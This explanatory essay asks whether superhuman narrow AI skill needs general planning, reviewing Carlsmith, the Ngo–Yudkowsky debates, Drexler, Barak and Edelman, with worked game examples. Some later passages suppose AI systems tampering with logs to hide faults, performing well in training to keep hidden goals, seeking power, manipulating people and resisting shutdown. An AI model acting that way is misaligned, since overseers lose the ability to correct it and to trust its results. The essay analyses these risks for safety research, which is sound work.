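# Does superhuman skill at a narrow task require general planning ability?

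## What counts as narrow skill and what counts as planning

A narrow artificial intelligence (AI) system is very good at a limited set of tasks and has no comparable ability outside them. Chess programs are the standard example. General planning ability means being able to plan towards new goals in unfamiliar domains, as people do when they organise a wedding or start a company. AI researchers and philosophers disagree about whether a system could far exceed humans at something as hard as medical diagnosis or theorem proving without general planning ability.

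Much of the interest in this question comes from worries about safety. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) argues that the most serious danger lies in AI systems that plan with a broad and accurate picture of the world, because power over humans would help them with almost any objective. Systems that do not seek power could still do a lot of damage, but Carlsmith thinks people could contain it much more easily, since those systems would not try to hold on to their power when someone tried to stop them. Developers might be able to build a superb drug-designing system that lacks the dangerous planning ability, but only if such narrow skill can exist without it.

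In September 2021, the AI safety researchers Ngo and Yudkowsky began a long written debate on a version of this question, under the heading of deep and shallow problem-solving patterns. They returned to it later that month in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. One key disagreement was whether a system that memorises patterns can learn to reason reliably about new domains by memorising more and deeper patterns, or whether its algorithms would first have to change sharply.

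### Narrow and superhuman

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues that the contrast between narrow and general intelligence is misleading. It gives the usual examples of narrow systems: a self-driving car cannot make a legal chess move even with a chessboard in full view of its cameras, and the best chess program cannot find its way to city hall. But humans, too, succeed only at a small range of tasks and in a small range of environments. Because there are countless possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them, the paper concludes that generality comes in degrees and along many dimensions, with no sharp break between narrow and general.

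That objection seems right, but the question still makes sense. A system is narrowly competent if it performs very well on some bounded set of tasks and not comparably well on others. For a chess program, the gap is so large that any reasonable weighting of tasks would show it. The objection is stronger for chatbots, which surpass people at some tasks and struggle with others that people find easy. For chatbots, it may be more useful to ask which abilities occur together than whether the whole system is narrow.

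"Superhuman" here means better than the best human at the task. By that standard a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic, and nobody thinks it plans, so the dispute is about tasks that people seem to do by thinking ahead. Chess is the best-studied of these, partly because Elo ratings provide a good measure of playing strength. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to win about 76 of 100 games, counting a draw as half a win.

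### The parts of planning

Planning is choosing an action by using a model of the world to compare what different courses of action would lead to. It has three ingredients: the model, some candidate actions, and a way of evaluating outcomes. Write $s$ for a situation and $a$ for an action. The model $m$ predicts the situation $m(s,a)$ that follows when the planner does $a$ in $s$. A value function $V$ gives each situation a number for how good the planner's prospects are from there. A policy, $\pi$, is a mapping from situations to actions, and the policy that always picks the highest-valued action is

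$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a V(m(s,a)).$$

In words: try out each action in the model, see how good the resulting situation is, and take the best.

With a perfect value function, one step of this would be enough. Value functions for hard problems are far from perfect, and search makes up for some of the error. Search is planning by explicitly working through possible future moves, step by step, when a decision is due. Depth-limited search goes a fixed number of moves ahead, applies a rough evaluation $f$ to the situations it reaches, and carries the numbers back to the present. For a game with two players,

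$$V_0(s) = f(s), \qquad V_d(s) = \max_a V_{d-1}(m(s,a)) \ \text{ or } \ \min_a V_{d-1}(m(s,a)),$$

with the maximum on the planner's own turn and the minimum on the opponent's, since the opponent will pick whatever is worst for the planner.

The mathematician Claude Shannon described how a computer could choose chess moves by looking ahead before any computer could play the game well. His paper *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) gives a small example in which White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. After Black's best replies, the positions are worth +1, −7 and −6 to White, so White plays the move that leads to +1. The formula for evaluating positions can be crude. Shannon's sample formula counts 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for things like weak pawns and freedom of movement.

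### Twenty-one counters

A much smaller game makes it easier to see what planning adds. Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Ferguson solves it in *Game Theory* by working backwards from the end. With one, two or three counters left, the player to move takes them all and wins. With four left, the player to move loses, because any move leaves the opponent one, two or three. With five, six or seven, the player to move can leave four and win. With eight, the player to move loses again, and the pattern repeats, so a player wins by always leaving a multiple of four. From 21, the only winning move is to take one counter, leaving 20.

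Three different programs can play this game perfectly. The first follows every possible continuation to the end of the game before each move. From the full pile, there are 223,317 complete lines of play. (The count for each pile is the sum of the counts for the three piles just below it.) The second looks up its move in a table with one entry for each pile size from 1 to 21. The third applies one rule, "leave a multiple of 4". An opponent who saw only their moves would have no good way to tell them apart.

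The difference shows when the rules change. Suppose players may now take up to four counters. Under the new rules, Ferguson's method gives multiples of 5 as the piles to leave. A player who sticks to the old rule still opens correctly by taking one and leaving 20, a multiple of both 4 and 5. If the opponent then takes two, 18 counters remain. Following the old rule, the player takes two and leaves 16, but the right move is to take three and leave 15. The opponent can now win by taking one and leaving 15. If both continue this way, the player eventually leaves four counters, and the opponent takes them all.

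The table does no better. If its entries are to take one counter wherever every move used to lose, it now has a wrong move for 12 of the 17 pile sizes from which the player to move can win. But a programmer can repair the search program by changing one number in its model, the largest number of counters a player may take. The program then finds the move that leaves 15 counters, even if no one has worked out the new theory.

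But someone or something has to change that number. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (learning from reward by trial and error), includes a maze experiment that shows how a program can fail to update its model. Three programs learned a model of the maze and used it to plan. After 3,000 steps the experimenters opened a shortcut, leaving the old route intact, and two of the three programs never switched. Their models contained no shortcut, so the more they planned, the less likely they were to find it by exploring. Search can adapt only to what its model represents correctly, and the counter-taking program's model covers only counters, so that program can't adapt to anything else.

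### Who did the planning?

A player who follows "leave a multiple of 4" does not need to think ahead, because the rule stores the result of earlier planning. The derivation above counts as planning because it uses a model of the game, considers the available moves, and compares where they lead. Sutton and Barto define planning as any computation that takes a model and produces or improves a policy, so on their definition all the planning can happen before the game starts.

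Shannon noted that a chess machine could in principle look up its moves in a "dictionary" of every position, with entries that come from exhaustive calculation or from a chess master. The machine would play without planning, relying on the planning that went into the entries. Amortised planning is a similar but practical method that trains a policy to give the answers that search would give.

But a program can learn a good policy without planning at any stage. In another of Sutton and Barto's mazes, with 47 positions, a program with no model learned a near-optimal route by trial and error in about 25 runs. A program that also planned, by adding 50 simulated steps to each real one, needed three runs to find a route about as good.

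A table can replace thought in the counter game because the game is tiny. Shannon estimated that chess has roughly 10<sup>43</sup> possible positions, too many for a dictionary that lists a move for each, and about 10<sup>120</sup> possible games, too many to search to the end. (At one variation per microsecond, the first move would take more than 10<sup>90</sup> years.) He also didn't expect anyone to find a simple exact rule for playing chess, since the rules of the game are so arbitrary and complicated. So any strong player has to handle positions that nobody has ever worked out. The counter game doesn't show whether a compact policy could do that by picking up regularities that hold across many positions, or whether it would need to look ahead.

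### Four things people call planning

People disagree about whether a skill "needs planning" partly because they use the word for different things. The plainest meaning is explicit search, as in the counter-taking program. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, and its successors AlphaZero and MuZero as planners on these grounds. His term is "agentic planning", which means making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. He adds that AlphaGo's model covers only the Go board.

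A trained neural network might also look ahead internally. Look-ahead, in the broad sense, is any use of information about future moves to choose the present one, and a network could do some of this while computing its answer, even if no part of the program lists moves and replies. This is hard to detect from outside. Carlsmith regards it as an open question whether AlphaStar, a program that plays the computer game *StarCraft*, does something "close enough" to representing the long-term consequences of its actions. By his standard, a system is close enough if thinking of it as a planner predicts its behavior well, whatever algorithm it uses. The counter game suggests one way to apply that standard, which is to change the circumstances and see whether the moves change sensibly. Another is to examine the network's internal computations.

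General planning ability requires more than either of these. A system with this ability can take on a goal nobody trained it for, in an unfamiliar domain, and acquire or assemble a model good enough to plan with. Searching deeper would never give the counter-taking program this ability.

Finally, planning can mean pursuing goals in the open world, which is what most of the safety debate is about. Carlsmith's central examples are ordinary human ones, such as planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it. For the dangerous cases he adds "strategic awareness", which roughly means that the system has a model of the world good enough to predict the effects of having more computing power, or of trying to stop humans from switching it off. A system could be able to plan in many domains without pursuing goals in this sense. It might draw up an excellent business plan on request,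 but Carlsmith would not count it as an agentic planner unless it chose its outputs to promote some objective of its own. A system might also plan only once it has a task and have no goals between tasks.

Goal-directedness is a related but looser notion. It is a tendency to select actions because they bring about some outcome, and to change them when circumstances change. The counter-taking search program has this tendency within its game and the rule-follower mostly lacks it, although both win every winnable game under the original rules. A thermostat is a borderline case. Carlsmith remarks that people are happier to say a thermostat is "trying" to keep a house warm than to say it is planning to.

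These meanings are easy to confuse. Strong chess may require looking ahead, but that does not imply that a superhuman chess player can plan in other domains, let alone that it wants anything outside the game.

### Three claims and the evidence for them

Optimism about narrow AI can rest on any of three claims, and evidence for one of them may do little for the others.

The weakest claim is that superhuman narrow skill is possible without general planning, and one clear case would prove it. The calculator is such a case for arithmetic, and Shannon's dictionary is one for chess if storage is unlimited, but the interesting version of the claim concerns hard tasks and systems that someone could build. For these, the difficulty is mainly in showing that general planning is absent. Failure at an unfamiliar task is weak evidence by itself, because the system may have had no way to take in the problem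 or act on it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the example of an autonomous vehicle in a chess tournament, where its incompetence shows little about its intelligence.

A stronger claim is that training tends to produce skill of this kind. A single example cannot establish a tendency, but it would help to have evidence from many systems and training methods about what the systems learn, how far it transfers, and whether wider abilities appear as performance rises. Carlsmith gives two reasons why wider abilities might appear. Training one broad planner and adapting it to each task might be the most efficient way to automate many tasks. Planning might also emerge as a by-product if developers train a system hard enough on something else, such as predicting text.

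Research on human experts bears only indirectly on both of these claims, because every human expert also has general abilities, including planning. Studies of chess grandmasters can show how much of their skill is specific to chess, but not how well they would play without their general abilities. Carlsmith also thinks that arguments that an AI system will need an ability because humans use it for the same task have a poor track record.

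The claim that matters most in practice is that AI systems limited in this way would be safe and useful enough to rely on, as various proposals for limited AI assume. Neither of the other two claims implies it. Testing it requires evidence about which tasks people most want done, how much worse limited systems are at them, and whether the limits hold in use. Carlsmith puts most weight on usefulness. To him, running experiments or selling products in a complex and novel environment seems to require planning, and he says he would take substantial comfort from learning that it doesn't. He also describes how limits on individual systems might fail to limit the whole. In his example, one system proposes business plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. Together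 they pursue the company's long-term earnings, though no single system does.

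## The view that narrow skill can stand alone

People once regarded chess as the pinnacle of human reasoning, but the algorithm that mastered it is, in Ngo's words, "essentially useless for real-world tasks". Go required more flexible learning methods, but the programs that beat the best players still couldn't do anything else. In the write-up for his debate with Yudkowsky, Ngo adds the computer games *StarCraft* and *Dota*, and protein folding, which means predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. In each case, people had expected the solution to need a much more general system than the one that worked.

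He expected this to continue until after AI systems were superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many types of scientific research. That goes a long way beyond the record. (Success in mathematics wouldn't settle his argument with Yudkowsky, who was comfortable with a machine proving the Riemann hypothesis and drew the line at designing nanomachinery.)

The problems on Ngo's list also suit specialised systems unusually well. A game has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play it millions of times. In protein folding, researchers can check a predicted shape against a measured one. These cases show that a problem's difficulty for humans is a poor guide to how much generality a machine will need. They are weaker evidence about running a company, because nobody can rerun a year with a different strategy.

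### Understanding without ambition

Ngo also argues, in the first of his conversations with Yudkowsky, that AI systems trained mainly to predict things would by default lack much of the machinery people use to pursue goals. They might understand the world much better than humans and still be "significantly less agentic". He admits that the word is vague, but gives two examples. Being a chief executive takes coherence over long periods, long-term memory, motivation and the ability to monitor one's own thinking, while mathematics, he thinks, is much more about recognising patterns.

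Ngo's clearest case is a theorem-prover, perhaps one that learns by solving problems that another system sets. He thought it could go far beyond human level without having any goals about the outside world, though Yudkowsky thought he was underestimating how much the two abilities have in common. Ngo had in mind a system that understands mathematics, and perhaps several other sciences, more deeply than people do. "Narrow" is therefore not quite the right word, since such a system could know a great deal about many subjects but lack the drive and stamina to do anything with that knowledge.

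As evidence, he cited GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do some reasoning without being very agentic. He said he would be significantly less optimistic if developers had needed to train language models on tasks in complex reinforcement-learning environments before the models could reason.

Humans are both intelligent and ambitious, but the ambition may not come from the intelligence. Ngo suggests that people want to take over the world mainly because it resembles "things we evolved to do", like taking over the tribe. When Yudkowsky challenged this, Ngo agreed that it isn't the only reason. Evolution has done very little to optimise human brains for science, however, so Ngo concludes that an AI as good at science as Einstein should be significantly easier to build than one that good at taking over the world.

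Ngo attributes the gap between humans and chimpanzees to bigger brains, a rich culture, and small changes in motivation and attention, such as infants' focus on language and mimicry. He doubts that the underlying algorithms changed much, because the two species' brains are very similar and their lines separated recently. This is his answer to the objection that humans seem to have acquired one general ability and then used it for everything. On his account, chimpanzees are fairly general thinkers whose intelligence did not evolve for science or technology. An AI system trained only to answer questions would be in a similar position. Even if it answered questions as well as humans, training it to act in the world as well as they do would be more like teaching chimpanzees science than like teaching an adult a new abstract subject.

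Beth Barnes, another participant, wrote in a comment on Ngo's draft that predicting the world and influencing it may have much more in common than surviving among chimpanzees and doing science do. I think this difference is the weak point of the analogy.

 

A system that can predict how customers will respond to a price rise already has most of what it needs to set the price. A good predictor has the model that planning needs, so someone only has to add candidate actions and a way to score the results.

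The ability to work for long periods may be harder to add. Ngo imagines a system trained on experiments that last a few hours or days. If it ran for a month, it would forget what it was doing, because its training never rewarded a long memory. But systems can work beyond the lengths they were trained on. Yudkowsky mentioned a language model, Transformer-XL, that trained on passages of roughly 380 tokens (word fragments) and then handled about 4,000, and Ngo said a tenfold increase didn't surprise him.

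### Services instead of an agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services. Translation, theorem proving and aircraft design would each be a separate service that does a bounded task for a client. Together, the services could do nearly everything people want done without any of them being a general agent.

He starts by distinguishing learning from competence. People call a child intelligent for learning fast and an expert intelligent for performing well. An expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories could still solve problems very well. Learning and performing are hard to separate in humans, but software developers routinely separate them. They train a system, freeze it, release copies, and use the pooled experience of those copies to train the next version. The released system need not contain whatever produced its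 skill, much as a player can win the counter game by following the rule "leave a multiple of 4" without knowing the reasoning behind it.

Drexler describes general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and argues that this too can be provided as a service. Some systems would propose products and others would design, test or criticise them, but none would have to modify itself or have goals beyond its task. He expects AI systems to offer planning as well as design, with people deciding what to build. He accepts that someone could combine services into an agent, but argues that a general agent is unnecessary.

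Translation is Drexler's main example. The best possible translator might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but its job is to turn one text into another and stop. Drexler argues that optimising it for quality and efficiency would direct all that knowledge at translation and remove abilities that use resources without helping. He says skills far from a system's task will be "reliably absent", so a translation system would be unable to steer a vehicle, just as a race car can't carry a busload of passengers.

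This depends on developers penalising abilities the task doesn't need, but developers of language models let them acquire broad abilities. GPT-3, released a year after Drexler's report, was trained to predict text and could translate, write verse and answer trivia questions. Drexler could fairly reply that predicting every kind of text is not a bounded task. But developers found the unbounded task worth training on, as we would expect from Carlsmith's point about the efficiency of one broad system.

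Drexler accepts that general learning ability might require open-ended, human-like experience. He thinks developers could still use the resulting system to make compact systems that lack the knowledge and goals that would make them dangerous, because extracting a skill can be easier than learning it from scratch.

### Short plans and long plans

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman distinguish systems with short-term goals from systems with long-term goals. A short-term goal yields something that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design, software or a won game of chess. A long-term goal, such as raising a company's market value over a decade, takes planning over years and across many people. Short-term goals can also involve planning, as when a chess program sacrifices its queen to win later.

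They accept for the sake of argument that someone will build a powerful AI system with long-term goals, but they doubt that it would have a decisive advantage over people with short-term AI to help them. They ask the reader to imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other run entirely by AI.

Their main reason is that everyone finds the future harder to predict the further ahead they look. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple one over a few days, but its advantage shrinks further out as both models' forecasts approach the historical average. If business and politics behave like this, extra intelligence should help an AI engineer much more than an AI chief executive.

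That may be right about forecasting, but long-term success also depends on other things. A planner who can't predict next year can still save money, keep options open and react quickly when something changes. Much of this takes short-term skill, which is where Barak and Edelman expect AI to be strongest.

Barak and Edelman also use test scores that Swedish men received when they entered the army. Doctors averaged about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees averaged about 0.85, but earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman take this to suggest that jobs with longer horizons depend less on the kind of quick information processing at which AI excels. The evidence is thin, because chief executives' scores rise with the size of the firm, from only about 0.4 at the smallest, and the tests don't measure experience or judgement.

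Their argument about training is stronger. Suppose a system gets a reward only after $H$ steps, and each step has a probability $p$ of leading to a dead end. The chance of reaching the reward is

$$(1-p)^H.$$

With $p$ at 1%, that is about 37% for 100 steps and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 steps. Unlike a chess program, a system acting in the world usually can't go back to an earlier point and try something else. Barak and Edelman therefore expect developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives. The difficulty shrinks, though, if developers can reward progress along the way or start from a system that already avoids most dead ends.

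Barak and Edelman use GPT-3 to argue that a system trained like this wouldn't plan beyond its task. Once a text has repeated the word "blah" about ten times, the next "blah" is easy to predict. A system that tried to maximise its total score could accept a few bad predictions at the start so that all its later ones would be easy. GPT-3 doesn't do this, because its training rewarded it for predicting the next piece of human text, and never for steering the text towards something predictable.

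Commenters on the essay objected that short-term training could still produce long-term goals. For example, a company might train a coding system on how well its software seems to run. If some versions of the system tamper with the logs to hide faults, the company trains against that when it finds out. The resulting system might not tamper at all, or it might avoid only the tampering that people would eventually notice, in which case it has learned to look further ahead than anyone intended. Worse, a system that had acquired a long-term goal might do well in training in order to keep that goal, and its scores would look the same as those of a system with no goal beyond the task.

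Barak and Edelman concede in a footnote that long-term goals could arise by accident, but think preventing this would be easier than giving the right goals to a system deliberately built to have long-term ones. They also point out that long-term AI would dominate only if such goals emerged in every powerful system in several key fields. These arguments are a good defence of the claim that skill without long-term goals is possible, but they give weaker support to the claim that training tends to produce it. They also offer little reassurance to a company that can't tell whether its system has long-term goals.

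Science is also hard to classify as short-term work. A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay gave the example of Richard Hamilton, who outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. Mathematicians can judge a finished proof on its own merits, but finding it may take a decades-long research programme.

### Specialists that still plan

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue, much like Chilson and Schwitzgebel, that human intelligence is itself specialised. People think their intelligence is general because they don't notice the tasks they can't do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he has no hope of beating a good program, so he is good at chess only by human standards. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had objected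 that the brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough of these.

Someone who can plan a wedding, a garden and a military campaign has general planning ability, even though many mathematical functions are beyond the human brain.

A more practical argument for building specialists is that a system with fixed resources can devote all of them to one task, while training on several tasks at once can worsen performance on each. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold, which made large gains in protein folding with training and design choices specific to that problem. They doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry would do as well on proteins.

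Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which is roughly that no learning method beats any other on average across all possible problems. But nobody needs a system for all possible problems, and the ones people care about have a lot in common. Goldfeder and colleagues also concede that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, and that a broad system might match a specialist if it had specialised parts inside, which leaves plenty of room for general systems.

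On planning, the paper only partly supports the view. Its proposed goal for the field, "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", is a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks they can't. The measure of success is how fast it learns. Goldfeder and colleagues don't insist on a particular design, but they think world models are a promising way to get there, because a system that has one can plan, and can take on a new task with few or no examples. Such a system would come close to having general planning ability, even if each skill it acquired was narrow.

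Drexler's separation of learning from competence could reconcile the two positions. A general planner could do the learning, and developers could then release specialists that do the work. General planning ability would still exist in that case, and someone would have to decide who gets to use it.

### What this predicts about experts and machines

If narrow skill can stand alone, human experts should lose most of their advantage when they leave their field. A chess grandmaster should have no special talent for running a business, and practice at one skill should do little for unrelated ones. Much of what experts do quickly should also depend on stored knowledge, with little new planning. These findings would support the view only indirectly, but the opposite findings would make it harder to believe.

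The view makes more direct predictions about machines. A very strong chess program should be possible without any search during play. A specialised system should stay incompetent at other tasks as it goes from good to superhuman at its own. Ngo's argument also implies that how long a task a system can manage should depend mostly on the length of its training tasks, and shouldn't increase just because the system understands more. The strongest evidence against the view would be a system that trained intensively on one kind of problem and could then plan well in unrelated fields without further training.

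## The view that hard problems need general problem-solving

When Ngo and Yudkowsky published their conversations of 5 and 8 September 2021, Yudkowsky added a note asking readers not to pick out his "main" argument, because what he says depends on where the other person gets stuck. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, drafted a summary that began with that phrase. Yudkowsky explained to Shah by email that he had tailored his answers to Ngo's questions. The answers do form a connected argument, but some of its steps are much stronger than others.

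The view is roughly that hard problems are searches for actions that lead to good outcomes, and that much the same machinery is useful for such searches in every domain. So if training makes a system good enough at one hard problem, the system will also be good, or nearly good, at others.

Yudkowsky was predicting what the first powerful systems built with methods like today's will be like. He thinks people who understood minds well enough could build almost any kind, including a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5. So he accepts that a system could have superhuman narrow skill without general planning, but he denies that training will tend to produce one for the tasks that matter most to him.

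### Problems as searches

Ngo had suggested that an AI system could understand the world much better than people do while being much less agentic. Yudkowsky replied that this would contradict his picture of what the problems are. Solving one means finding an input. The world, or a proof checker, turns the input into a result, and a scoring function rates the result. With $R$ for the result and $S$ for the score, the task is to find

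$$x^{*} = \arg\max_x S(R(x)).$$

A planner choosing its next action is a special case in which $x$ is the action, a world model stands in for $R$, and a value function stands in for $S$. But $x$ could also be a proof, a molecule or a ten-year business plan.

Yudkowsky uses "search" more broadly than a chess programmer would. In one of his examples, a cat misses a mouse, and small changes happen all over its brain. Next time, the changed parts respond a little differently, without obviously searching through anything, yet the cat catches mice from many different starting positions. Yudkowsky calls this "consequentialism", meaning something close to what this field usually calls goal-directedness, not the ethical theory.

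The definition is so broad that the first link is hard to deny but proves little. Even a calculator fits it, because it finds the number that scores highest for being correct. The form of a problem doesn't determine what kind of machinery will solve it, so the argument also needs the claim that the same kind of machinery solves different hard problems.

### Red cars and blue cars

Ngo asked why training should produce general problem-solvers when other kinds of systems might score just as well. Yudkowsky answered that a hard problem contains many subproblems. A learner could find a separate trick for each, but it is easier to handle them all with patterns that overlap and work together. He expects most learning processes to find those patterns first, and the patterns will also work on other problems.

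The counter-taking game shows how this could happen. Suppose a program learns to play with piles of up to 21 counters, under ten versions of the rules, where the most a player can take per turn ranges from one counter to ten. It could memorise 210 answers, one for each combination of pile size and limit, or it could learn a single rule, which is to leave a number of counters divisible by the limit plus one. The rule is much more compact, and it also works when the limit is 11, which the program never practised.

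In Yudkowsky's own comparison, it would be hard to train a system to drive red cars very well without bringing it close to driving blue ones. The system may never drive a blue car, and its task doesn't require it to. But it has learned nearly everything it would need to drive one, so "you get the blue car capability whether you like it or not". Developers might be able to build a system that drives only red cars, but that would take extra work.

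The comparison with driving red and blue cars explains the claim well but gives little reason to believe it. Driving skill carries over because colour makes no difference to driving. Ngo doubts that the difference between proving theorems and manipulating people is as superficial. The rule for the counter game works for every limit but doesn't help with chess.

Yudkowsky argues that real domains have a lot in common. He points out that humans can design cars even though they have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex". He used this example in 2008 against the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI systems to need separate training in many domains. GPT-3 later generalised more widely, with a simpler design, than even Yudkowsky had argued for. He also points out that the genes that helped our ancestors chip handaxes and outwit each other later enabled people to become nuclear engineers,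 even though our ancestors gained nothing from nuclear power plants.

All of this shows that one learning system can master many subjects. It is weaker evidence that training on one subject brings skill at others, since car designers study for years and GPT-3 learned from text about nearly everything. Developers could still follow Drexler and release only specialists, even if a general learner produced them.

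In reply to the argument from evolution, Ngo also pointed out that the genome is too small to pass on what parents know, so every child has to learn about the world from the beginning, and evolution had to favour general learners. A neural network keeps what it has learned, and developers can copy it whole. Yudkowsky accepted the genome bottleneck as a reason why humans generalise so well, and said that a theorem-prover trained without anything like it would probably be slower to generalise to taking over the world. This considerably weakens the evidence from evolution.

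Yudkowsky also argued that people who don't know how thinking works will imagine abilities to be more separate than they are. Ngo answered that ignorance can also make people lump abilities together, and Yudkowsky agreed. For example, someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would expect anything that can see to be able to hear. Neither argument helps much without some idea of which bias is larger.

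### Shallow minds and the ABC conjecture

Yudkowsky described GPT-3 as a huge collection of memorised "shallow" patterns. A shallow pattern works on problems close to its source examples, while a deep one captures a structure that turns up in many places. He suggested telling them apart by checking whether a system fails on a problem slightly outside its training data. He would have liked to use the example of a model that can multiply 27 by 18 but can't find the area of a 27-by-18-metre rectangle. However, Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, had shown that the two tasks were "kinda awfully proximal".

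In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky tried to say what deep thinking involves. Yudkowsky's examples included discarding the generalisations behind one's previous answers, inventing new ways to represent a question, and working out which questions to ask. He thought AlphaGo was probably thinking more deeply than Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, but the difference was smaller than some people had expected Go to require.

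Yudkowsky said that human mathematics is "very much about goals", since people prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. But he conceded that a shallow system might be able to find a machine-readable proof of a single theorem slightly beyond human reach, such as the ABC conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of two whole numbers and their sum. The system would learn a great many fairly shallow proof patterns through self-play, without ever abstracting mathematics as deeply as people do, and "the sheer width of memory and sheer depth of search" would make up the difference. Yudkowsky wasn't sure this would work, but it was consistent with his model of intelligence.

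He added that such a system would need an outer program like AlphaZero's to direct the search, and that this program might be powerful enough without being able to reflect on itself. If so, it would be plausible to build a superhuman theorem-prover that wasn't agentic.

Given this concession, a machine's proof of a famous conjecture would be only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view. The concession doesn't apply to the deeper mathematical mind that Ngo had imagined.

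Nate Soares, who moderated the conversations, made a stronger claim in comments published by MIRI, the research institute where he and Yudkowsky worked. He thought that "good" theorem-proving, as opposed to "bad" versions, was "a hair's breadth away from full AGI" (artificial general intelligence). This would be a bold prediction if he had said how to recognise a good version, but he didn't, so anyone can call a theorem-prover bad because it turned out not to be general.

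### Why nanomachinery is different

On 14 September, Ngo and Yudkowsky tried to settle which tasks would be too dangerous. Yudkowsky's example was getting an AI system to build something that can make two strawberries, identical at the level of cells but not of molecules, and put them on a plate. He thought the first system able to do this would also be able to end the world. He suggested that the critical threshold was something like inventing an engineering discipline in a field where nobody can easily run many detailed simulations.

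A proof checker can check proofs quickly and exactly, so a theorem-prover can train on millions of problems. A system that designs molecular machines can't get feedback as easily, because real tests are expensive and full simulations cost far more. Ngo suggested training another narrow system to supply the missing data. Yudkowsky replied that if people don't have enough samples to train the designer, they don't have enough to train the system that makes samples either. That holds if both systems need the same data, but a rough simulator might need much less.

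The designer would therefore have to work with very few tests. It would need to form hypotheses about the physical world and choose experiments that could distinguish between them, which is already planning. AlphaFold does neither, and in Yudkowsky's view it lacks both the concepts that nanotechnology would need and the machinery to invent them. He asked why a system powerful enough to do all this would fail to notice that the world contains humans, or the system itself.

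Ngo thought a system could have a limited ability to reason about causes. Yudkowsky allowed for a middle case, in which a system analyses data from a particle collider that it neither built nor ran. He called this more dangerous than mathematics but perhaps less dangerous than experimental science.

Ngo then asked how much extra reward a nanoengineering system would get from starting to model humans, compared with getting better at nanoengineering. That seems like the right question for a system trained by reward. Yudkowsky answered with the example of how nuclear engineers evolved, which has the same genetic bottleneck problem as before.

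They also disagreed about how much theory engineering needs. Ngo said that the deep principles behind engines weren't crucial to building the early ones. Yudkowsky replied that steam engines didn't work until people had the mathematics of heat. Ngo didn't dispute this, but the history supports him more than he realised. Thomas Newcomen's steam engines pumped water out of mines from 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines. People can sometimes build a new kind of machine mostly by tinkering. But tinkering takes many cheap trials, and Yudkowsky's point about nanotechnology is that trials are expensive.

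Yudkowsky said that an AI system could "perhaps" design nanomachines the way a beaver builds dams, with specialised abilities and no general capacity to learn, "but not by default". He noted that no animal has evolved to smelt iron and give itself metal claws, though these would be useful. He admitted that animals are an unreliable guide to what AI can do, since no animal plays chess either.

### Danger in the plan

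Yudkowsky had a separate argument that would apply even to a system with no ambitions. Ngo had proposed an AI that makes plans much better than any human's but only writes them down for people to read. Yudkowsky couldn't see why that would make it safe, because he thought the danger came from "the work you're trying to do". If an AI designs nanomachines, he argued, it makes no obvious difference whether it sends DNA sequences straight to a laboratory or a person retypes them into an email.

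Suppose someone asks a question-answering system for a plan to cure cancer. The system has to find one that would work among an enormous number of possible plans. Many of those begin by acquiring money, computing power or influence, because these help with almost any project. A plan that gets them by harming people may score as well as one that doesn't, unless the scoring covers everything people care about. The plan also can't list what to do after every possible result of every experiment, because there are too many. It will probably have to include a way of making new plans as results come in, in which case the answer contains a planner even if the system that wrote it wasn't one.

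Soares gave the example of a start-up plan that succeeds almost every time anyone follows it. To be that reliable, the plan would need ways to deal with whatever competitors do, perhaps including ways to find and exploit their psychological weaknesses. A plan that can overcome so many obstacles may also overcome a person's attempts to stop it.

People could read the plans and reject the bad ones, but this gets difficult if good plans are rare. If one plan in a hundred is both effective and safe, picking it out takes about 7 bits of information. If it is one in ten billion, it takes only $\log_2 10^{10}$, or about 33 bits, but a reviewer who draws plans at random and spends ten hours on each would need, on average, about 11 million years to find a good one. Developers can avoid this by having people compare plans and training the system towards the better ones, which works even when none of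 the early plans is any good. However, this rewards the plans that people rate highly, which may not be the good ones. Ngo anticipated this objection when Yudkowsky asked him to guess the reply, but Yudkowsky said his point would hold even if the ratings were perfect, because a plan that works still steers the world towards some outcome.

Ngo described a possibly safer design, a planner that only solves hypothetical problems by taking a situation and a goal and returning a plan. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be somewhat safer, but thought it would become dangerous as soon as someone gave it the real world as the hypothetical situation. Ngo also wondered whether training could make a system spend 99% of its effort on the task and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that if a system that designs nanomachines spent 1% of its effort on killing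 its operators, that would be lethal.

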